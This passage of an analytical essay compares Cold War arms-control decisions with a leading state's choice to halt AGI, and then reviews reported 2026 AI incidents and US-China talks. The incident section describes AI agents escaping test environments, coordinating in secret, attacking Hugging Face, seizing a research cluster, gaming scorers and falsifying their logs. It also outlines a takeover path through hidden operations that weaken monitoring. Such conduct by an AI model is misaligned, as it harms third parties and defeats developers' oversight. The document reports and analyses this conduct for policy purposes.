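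The Atomic Energy Commission (1949), in a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, said it could not make the final decision on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Truman made it on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. According to later accounts, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said the United States had no choice but to go ahead.

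The earlier finding that a leader becomes more willing to halt as its lead shrinks applies to a joint halt. It doesn't conflict with Truman's decision to speed up when the American lead had just shrunk, because nobody had asked Moscow for a joint halt. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, which is the right question if they are going to try whatever the United States does. Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have tested whether the Russians would agree not to build it.

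The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested thermonuclear weapons in 1953 and 1955. Von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, describes the race as ending in a rough tie. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, which appeared after the government declassified the panel's report, judges that the panel's opposition to the bomb was basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, disagreed on one point, writing in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He may well have been right, but asking for the pledge would have risked little more than some delay, because the United States would still have had its atomic bombs.

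### Multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States first tested one in 1968, and the Soviet Union in 1973. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that led to the SALT I agreements took place between those dates, when a ban could still have kept MIRVs out of both arsenals.

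In April 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads, on terms the other was sure to refuse. The American proposal would have stopped testing and deployment but required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had always rejected. The Soviet proposal would have stopped production and deployment but allowed testing, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. The United States began deploying MIRVs two months later. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054, a gap that American officials could accept partly because MIRVs gave the United States more warheads.

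The American lead in MIRVs lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and by the late 1970s many Americans feared these missiles could destroy the US missile force in its silos. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations, had judged MIRVs by their value while only the United States had them. In 1974 he said he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully.

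The same talks produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which, after a 1974 amendment, limited each side to 100 ground-based interceptors at a single site. The negotiators agreed to limit missile defence when neither government had much confidence that it could stop a full attack by the other. They did not limit another technology that the United States wanted.

### Reykjavik

Eleven years after the treaty, President Ronald Reagan did come to believe in missile defence. In March 1983 he announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, including lasers in orbit. In talking points from October 1986, the White House called it "our best hope of a safer world", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first, destroy most of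 their missiles and use its defences to stop the few left.

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Note-takers on both sides recorded the final session. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) gives the two proposals, which were very close:

| | American text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| **ABM Treaty** | no withdrawal for ten years | no withdrawal for ten years |
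| **Work on missile defence** | whatever the treaty permits | no tests in space, only in laboratories |
| **By the end of 1991** | half of strategic arms gone | half of strategic arms gone |
| **By the end of 1996** | no offensive ballistic missiles | no strategic offensive arms |
| **After ten years** | either side may deploy defences | the two sides negotiate |

Reagan then said he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev said they could do that, and George Shultz, the American secretary of state, said "Let's do it." The only remaining dispute was over whether SDI research had to stay in the laboratory. In the Soviet record, the *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev offers to sign "in two minutes" if Reagan accepts that limit.

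Reagan gave several reasons for refusing to confine SDI to laboratories. He said researchers would eventually have to test their work outdoors. He compared SDI to a gas mask, arguing that it would protect against a madman who might build new missiles after the existing ones were gone. He also offered to share it with the Soviet Union. He returned most often to domestic politics, saying that he had promised not to give up SDI and that conservative critics were already "kicking his brains out". He asked Gorbachev to drop the word "laboratories" as a personal favour.

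Gorbachev replied that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain. But he said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed to destroy Soviet missiles while the United States tested a defence against them in space. He thought ten years of laboratory work should be enough for Reagan, who could still tell Americans that SDI was continuing.

Reagan had already agreed not to deploy SDI for ten years, and he said in the meeting that the United States might never build it, perhaps because it would cost too much. But he would not accept a limit on finding out whether it would work. A Soviet commission of scientists and officials had concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. If that was right, the laboratory limit would have ended before there was anything to deploy, and in return the Soviet Union would have given up its nuclear weapons.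 A sceptic of SDI would have thought this a very good deal, but Reagan thought the limit threatened the most promising protection against nuclear war that he knew of.

Reagan refused to limit SDI even though he took the nuclear danger seriously. He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and thought SDI would help do so safely. A leader convinced of AGI could reason the same way if he expected his own country's AI to defend it against dangerous AI built elsewhere. Telling him more about the danger might then make him more attached to the project.

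### How Moscow stopped insisting

In 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that the United States limit SDI before the two countries could agree on medium-range missiles in Europe. Soviet scientists' doubts that SDI would work played a part, but most of those doubts predated the change in policy, so they explain less of it than is commonly thought.

The commission that expected no prototypes before about 2000 started work shortly after Reagan's 1983 speech. Its chairman, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, also led a group that published sceptical reports. Yet in July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on a Soviet defence official's papers, explains that the defence industry saw SDI as a chance to get money for mostly existing projects. Political and military leaders who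 thought missile defences were destabilising had no alternative plan, and the industry did not usually consider such concerns.

Soviet officials also feared that missile defence technology could be used to attack, and doubts about whether it would work as a defence did not remove that fear. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) argues that they worried about "space-strike weapons", because a laser able to destroy a rising missile might also strike targets on the ground, almost without warning. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon. American physicists advised the State Department that such uses were possible but much less effective than nuclear weapons, so American officials told the Soviets that they did not intend to use the technology this way. Gorbachev had already said that neither side could rely on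 assurances of good intentions.

Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the defence ministry and industry for ways to counter an American missile defence. They proposed shortening missiles' engine burn time, rotating missiles so that a laser could not heat one spot, and fitting some with as many as ten second stages to give the defence more targets. Most of these measures used proven technology. Gorbachev said the Soviet Union could frustrate SDI for a tenth of what the Americans were spending.

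In February 1987 Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that SDI would never be militarily significant and that the Soviet Union should not make arms cuts depend on it. The Politburo discussed the question on 26 February, and in the notes of that meeting, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gromyko suggests removing medium-range missiles from the package, though he calls this a step backwards. Later that year the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty that eliminated about 2,700 of these missiles.

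Von Hippel, who helped organise the forum, thinks Sakharov's argument mattered, and Gorbachev wrote that the meeting had made a great impression on him. But von Hippel adds that a close adviser had urged the same step the day before the Politburo met, mainly because of public opinion in Europe and the United States. Westwick calls the story of Sakharov's influence "mythology" and notes that the Soviet Union kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range weapons until 1989. By then Gorbachev had replaced many of the officials who opposed him, and the Americans had moved from beam weapons to small interceptors that could not strike the ground. Podvig gives more weight to the countermeasures, which gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their forces. The full countermeasure programmes cannot by themselves explain the decision in February, because officials did not present them until July 1987,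 but some of the projects dated from 1984 or earlier.

Scientific doubt changed Soviet policy once officials had a cheap way to counter SDI and Gorbachev had the power to overrule those who benefited from matching it. The United States never accepted the limit it had refused at Reykjavik, although Congress came close to imposing it. According to von Hippel, Senator Sam Nunn told Reagan that SDI would lose much of its funding if the administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests in space.

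A follower could drop its objections to AGI, as the Soviet Union did with SDI in 1987, if it decided that the promised advantage wasn't real. That would make other agreements easier, but it would do less for the follower's safety than it did for the Soviet Union's. The Soviet Union lost nothing if SDI failed, whereas an American AI that escaped control could harm China whether or not Chinese officials had believed in AGI.

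### Limits that the United States accepted

By the early 1960s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth around the world. In 1961 Sakharov, who worried about genetic damage, urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to maintain a moratorium on testing. Khrushchev answered that he needed tests to show that the United States could not intimidate him, and the Soviet Union then exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both governments, and in 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

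The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground tests, which suited the United States because it had more experience with them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that confining Soviet tests underground would help to prolong American superiority. The military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. A complete ban would have restricted the development of new weapons much more, but the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered at most three.

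President Nixon went further with biological weapons. In November 1969 he announced that the United States would give them up and destroy its stocks, without waiting for any other country to do the same. American field trials had suggested that germs could kill over very large areas, but Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird favoured ending the programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep it. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

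Oppenheimer's panel had made this argument against the hydrogen bomb, and this time a president accepted it. One reason may be that biological weapons could have become a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons, which would have helped weaker states more than the United States. The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, and doing so discouraged others from developing them, though not the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme.

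### Which limits leaders accept

| Decision | Value to the leader | Confidence in its lead | Main fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb, 1946** | very high | high | other states getting the bomb | offered to give it up last; Soviet Union refused |
| **Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50** | high to Truman, low to his scientists | shaken by the Soviet test | the Soviet Union building it first | went ahead without proposing a joint ban |
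| **MIRVs, 1970–72** | high | high, but only for a few years | Soviet missile defences | left them out of SALT I |
| **Missile defence, 1986** | very high to Reagan | ahead in research, with no defence deployed | nuclear attack, and critics at home | accepted a delay in deployment; refused the laboratory limit |
| **Atmospheric tests, 1963** | moderate, since underground tests could go on | high | fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons | accepted |
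| **Biological weapons, 1969** | low | secondary, given its nuclear arsenal | a cheap weapon for weaker states | gave them up alone |

The United States accepted limits that preserved its lead or covered weapons it valued little, and it refused limits on weapons it valued highly. The hydrogen bomb decision depended heavily on who judged the weapon's value, since Truman and his scientific advisers disagreed about whether the country needed it. Six decisions by one country cannot prove a general rule. McNamara and Reagan, among others, said openly what they thought the technology was worth, so there is some evidence of its value to them apart from their decisions. Inferring that value from whether they gave a weapon up would make the pattern true by definition.

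The atomic bomb fits the pattern worst, because the United States offered to give up its most valuable weapon when no other country had one. The plan would have let the United States keep its lead until the last step, which makes the offer look less exceptional. Still, Baruch's proposal would have erased that lead if every country had complied, and no other American leader in these cases proposed giving up the country's lead in a weapon he valued highly.

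If AGI follows this pattern, a leader convinced of its value will refuse a halt but may accept safety rules that let development continue, much as the test ban let nuclear testing continue underground. The comparison is weaker for enforcement. Other countries could detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion or watch a missile's test flight. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is much harder to monitor, because its military and civilian uses are often identical and inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Biological weapons were also hard to monitor for similar reasons, and the Soviet Union took advantage of this.

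### The fear of setting fire to the atmosphere

A larger difference is that these weapons were unlikely to escape their owners' control. A hydrogen bomb can go off by accident, but it cannot resist being dismantled. Biological weapons carried more of this risk, and Nixon warned that their consequences could be uncontrollable. But most of the agents in the American arsenal, such as anthrax, did not spread easily from person to person. The leaders who refused limits could expect to keep control of whatever they built. The nearest exception is the fear among builders of the first atomic bomb that it might ignite the atmosphere.

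In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered physicists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this could not happen, but Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the work.

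Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculations in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were greater at every temperature. Their assumptions deliberately overstated the likelihood of ignition. They still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

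In a memoir published in 1956, Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer agreed nobody should ever make the bomb unless the physicists could reach a firm conclusion that it would not ignite the air or the sea. The remark about preferring Nazi slavery comes from this passage. Hendrycks and colleagues place Compton's decision after Germany's defeat, but the memoir dates the conversation to 1942, when the Americans feared that Germany would build a bomb first. If Compton remembered correctly, he set this limit while he thought he might be losing a race.

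The figure of three in a million is less reliable. It comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher than that, and that the calculations had come out slightly lower. No known wartime document contains the number, and the surviving calculations compare energy gained with energy lost rather than produce a probability. Bethe rejected the story in 1976 and said that ignition had never been a matter of chance, because the physics ruled it out.

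Even on the most favourable reading of Compton's account, he never had to decide whether to give up the bomb to protect the atmosphere, because his physicists told him the danger was not real. He was also a scientist managing part of a secret programme, and might not have been able to stop it if they had warned him that it was. Oppenheimer's colleagues could calculate whether nitrogen would burn, but nobody has a comparable calculation for whether people would lose control of AGI. A leader who set a limit as strict as Compton's would therefore have no agreed way to find out whether it had been met.

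## How evidence of danger changes a leading state's choice

Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of AGI, so a government has to estimate it from accidents, tests and expert opinion. New evidence should change that estimate. Whether it changes the government's decision also depends on how it affects what the government expects to gain from AGI.

The leader in the earlier game has an 80 percent chance of winning and faces a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good. It refuses a joint halt while it puts the danger below 6.25 percent, and its current estimate is 3 percent. Then AI agents at one of its companies break out of a test and attack another company. Officials think such an incident had a 60 percent chance of happening this year if AGI is going to escape control, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Because the incident is three times as likely in the dangerous case,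 it triples the odds of danger from 3:97 to 9:97, which raises the leader's estimate to 9/106, or about 8.5 percent. The leader now wants a joint halt, but the halt would need enforcement because the leader would still gain by cheating at any danger below 10 percent.

Officials who reason this way must also become less worried after a quiet year. With the same figures, a year without an incident should lower the estimate from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. An incident that was equally likely in both cases should not change the estimate, however frightening it was.

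A leader that starts out more confident of safety needs stronger evidence to change its mind. If it first put the danger at 1 percent, the same incident would raise its estimate only to 2.9 percent, and it would still refuse. It would need evidence nearly seven times as likely in the dangerous case as in the safe one. A leader that started at 0.1 percent would need evidence about 67 times as likely.

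A leader whose risk estimate has reached 8.5 percent may still refuse limits, because an incident that shows AI is dangerous also shows that it is powerful. Agents that can break into a company against their developer's wishes could, if they were obedient, break into a rival's military networks. If the incident convinces the leader that the prize is twice as large, the refusal threshold rises to about 11.8 percent, and the leader would still refuse at 8.5 percent. An increase of only 40 percent in the prize would be enough to cancel the incident's effect.

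A more powerful AI might also do more harm if it escaped. If the leader doubled its estimate of the harm as well as the prize, the threshold would return to 6.25 percent and the leader would want the halt. But an official who already assumed a catastrophe would mean human extinction could hardly raise that estimate.

### Three readings of an incident

Officials might see an incident as a fault that engineers can fix, as a weapon worth owning, or as a sign that control may fail. They might also see it as both a weapon and a sign of danger. In the example, these readings lead to different choices:

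| Reading | Chance of losing control | Leader refuses below | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fault that engineers can fix** | 3% | 6.25% | refuses a halt |
| **A weapon worth owning** | 3% | 11.8% | refuses a halt |
| **A sign that control may fail** | 8.5% | 6.25% | wants an enforceable halt |
| **A weapon and a sign that control may fail** | 8.5% | 11.8% | refuses a halt |

The incidents of 2026 gave officials some evidence for every row.

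### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The AI agents in the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to some private data and credentials. Agents later took over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

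Many of these agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They had already worked out the answers, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is good evidence that much of this was fixable. The company had not applied the protections it uses for its public products. When it later tested models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had noticed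 agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how serious this was.

An official could reasonably conclude that OpenAI needed better procedures. But controls that stop an agent from attacking do not explain why training made it inclined to attack. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had also rewarded some of the cheating. The hundredfold improvement applies only to behaviour in one hacking test, so the official should not divide her whole estimate of the danger by 100.

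The attack also made the agents look useful as a weapon. They found previously unknown security flaws, divided the work among themselves and coordinated an operation over several days. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The request was sensible for a company under attack, but a government that responded the same way would want more AI.

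OpenAI warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. That warning might make a government hurry, but it also gives the leader a reason to accept a halt, because its lead may not last. Suppose the incident persuades the leader that the prize is twice as large but that its chance of winning is only 70 percent. The refusal threshold is then 8.2 percent, so a leader that puts the danger at 8.5 percent wants the halt after all.

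Most of the evidence that control may fail comes from what the agents did when they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Many joined anyway. Some risked failing their own tests to gain information for the group. Others tried to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

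OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she compared the incident with the cheating known from AI systems six months earlier and said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She described how such an operation could gain influence over newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, until the company depended on systems it no longer controlled.

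Her estimate is a personal judgement, and one incident cannot show how far the next generation of models will go. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and, as she acknowledges, made little effort to hide from people. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. But the main facts don't depend on her forecast, and OpenAI's own account supports most of them.

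### Other evidence from 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Claude Mistook the Open Internet for a CTF*, 2026). The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left them connected.

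Anthropic's incident looks more like a fixable fault than OpenAI's does. Anthropic said that none of the models had deliberately tried to escape, and the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The breaches were less impressive as a demonstration of a weapon, though Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reported that two of the three victims had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

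The evidence about control was mixed. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, continued its attack after finding evidence that the target was real. Anthropic's latest model stopped when it recognised that it was on the internet. This may mean that newer models respect limits better, but comparing individual incidents provides only weak evidence. At a rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, a company that runs millions of agents should expect many failures.

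In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published an incident report on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. Rendall and colleagues cite this report, along with reports from METR and OpenAI, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to gain reward.

If a model's unrequested attacks stopped once the developer's safeguards were switched on, they would look like a fixable fault. An increase in completed attacks from one model to the next would be harder to interpret. The newer model might have attempted attacks more often, which would be evidence that control is getting harder, or succeeded in a larger share of its attempts, which would be evidence of a better weapon.

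A company might withhold a model after tests showed that it sometimes exceeded its authority. The delay would be an ordinary product decision if engineers could fix the problem, but if they couldn't, it would be evidence that a leading developer had built a model it could not trust. In either case, the company would still have the model, so a government could welcome the decision to withhold it and still want to use its capabilities.

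The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Officials should be careful when they combine these incidents as evidence. Two independent incidents, each three times as likely if the danger is real, would raise a 3 percent estimate of that danger's probability to about 22 percent. But the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches both occurred in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so someone who already knew about the first should learn less from the second.

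### What experts estimate

Expert surveys could give an official a better starting estimate than a guess. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Roussel and colleagues report that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent. They also cite an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent, but "bad" could include much less than a catastrophe.

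With the values used here, a leader that adopted an estimate of 5 percent would refuse a joint halt, and one that adopted 10 percent would accept it, so expert opinion does not settle the matter. Answers to the question about extinction may also understate the chance of losing control, since people could lose control of AI and survive.

The starting estimate would make a large difference after an incident. A leader that began at 5 percent would reach 13.6 percent after the incident in the earlier example, and would then want a halt even if it thought the prize had doubled.

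The 2023 survey predates the incidents of 2026, and more recent warnings are often less exact. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as adding that most people could die. This change of mind makes his warning significant, but an official who would refuse a halt at a 3 percent risk and accept one at 8 percent could not tell from "meaningful risk" which to choose.

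In a paper from the same month, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months. The paper brought together prominent academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior people from AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Its argument is about how quickly the danger could grow, and it does not estimate the probability of catastrophe.

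The result depends partly on r, a measure of how well a growing research workforce overcomes the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, stays steady if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

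They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. Researchers might run short of computing power for experiments, training runs that take three months or more might slow them down, and some tasks may be hard to automate. But tentative extrapolations suggest AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, so governments might have little time to find out which of these obstacles matter.

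Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose the opportunities and expertise needed to oversee AI research, and that misaligned systems could corrupt the training of their successors. They also write that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. An official who accepted this might conclude that AGI is both more dangerous and more valuable than she had thought, and still refuse a halt.

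### Whether a clear warning would come in time

Some evidence suggests that a clear warning leads to restraint. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards) on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the day it found evidence that Claude might have reached the internet. Both companies made real sacrifices, but they treated the incidents mainly as faults to fix and took steps they could reverse once they had improved their safeguards.

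Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is spreading, which would make a moratorium easier to reach. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gained more than 30,000 signatures, and polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A leader might therefore find public support for a halt. But this evidence gives little indication of how voters would weigh the danger against the prospect of losing to China, and leaders' priorities may differ from those of voters.

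A warning might also arrive too late. An OpenAI team saw signs of trouble in late May, and the company linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, about eight weeks later. If AI research were moving ten times as fast, those eight weeks would bring as much progress as about a year and a half does at today's pace. A government would then need more time to decide what the incident meant and negotiate with its rival.

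Future warnings may also be harder to see. Cotra doubts that another warning this clear will come before it is too late, because agents could cover their tracks better and companies could conceal problems. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. They add that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have led people to trust deterrence.

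Concealment would weaken even the evidence that officials did see. In the earlier example, an incident had a 60 percent chance of happening in the dangerous case and a 20 percent chance otherwise. If dangerous systems hid half of their incidents, officials would have only a 30 percent chance of seeing one in the dangerous case. An incident would then raise the leader's estimate from 3 percent to 4.4 percent, which is too low to change its decision. If the systems hid two-thirds of their incidents, seeing one would leave the estimate at 3 percent.

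A late warning would also need to be stronger, because it would come when the prize looked largest and closest. Suppose that by then the leader has doubled its estimate of the prize and puts its chance of winning at 95 percent. It would refuse a halt until its estimate of the danger reached 16.7 percent. If that estimate started at 3 percent, the leader would need evidence about 6.5 times as likely in the dangerous case as in the safe one, compared with 2.2 times in the original example. The leader might well see the warning as a reason to finish first and use its own AI for defence, as Reagan hoped to use SDI.

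Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. A leader that would refuse an immediate halt might still accept an agreement to halt if evidence of danger emerged. In the example, when the leader estimates the danger at 3 percent, the race is worth 3.1 to it, and it would lose that much by halting immediately. But it knows there is a 21 percent chance of an incident this year that would raise its estimate to 8.5 percent, and the race would then be worth −2.2. A reliable agreement to halt only after such an incident would therefore raise its expected payoff by about 0.5.

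The two governments would have to define the incident precisely beforehand and agree on who could verify it. They would also have to make the agreement hard to leave. If the incident made the prize look twice as large, the race would be worth 3.3 to the leader, and the leader would want to break the agreement just as it took effect.

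## What the United States has accepted and refused

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not say which incidents would count, and neither promised to slow AI development after one. The United States has agreed to other modest measures since the spring of 2026, but it has accepted no limit on how fast American companies develop frontier AI.

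### From winning the race to talking about it

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which aimed for American dominance in AI through lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI to allies. The plan supported research on controlling AI systems but set no limit on how capable they could become.

The Trump administration also had little interest in discussing AI with China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue a dialogue that began in 2024. That November, the dialogue produced an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan found the new administration "far more laissez-faire".

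The tone changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. In May, as Trump prepared to visit Beijing, officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were exploring an emergency channel for AI because of alarm in both capitals. They were not considering a slowdown. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a "winner-takes-all race".

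The administration went further at home. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report that favours a mutual slowdown, describes a secret licensing system for frontier models that is officially a voluntary framework, which Trump ordered in June. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

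These measures cost the companies sales, but they restricted only the release of models, and the companies could still train better ones. A government that saw Mythos mainly as a weapon would also have had reason to keep it from others. The framework also exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so Chinese open-weight models face fewer restrictions in the United States than the leading American models.

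### The companies ask for a slower pace

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, and Amodei proposed a way to do it in his September essay.

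On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, had already rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. The Center for American Progress points out that this reason depends on China's behaviour, so Chinese cooperation might change his mind or reveal that he had other reasons. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China.

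Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this statement undercuts the industry's usual claim that it is in a race it cannot leave. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not persuaded that the industry needed to slow down.

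Trump was not persuaded either. He had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his term for AI in general, "exactly where it is". He said China agreed, and wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice.

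Five days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The outside auditors would partly fill the role of the evaluators Amodei wanted, but none of these commitments would slow development.

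### What the September summit produced

The White House announced the results of the summit in a fact sheet on 25 September. The two governments established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for incidents and, according to the White House, to use Trump's term for the technology. Neither government accepted a limit on training, computing power or capability.

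Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, immediately wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

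Analysts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

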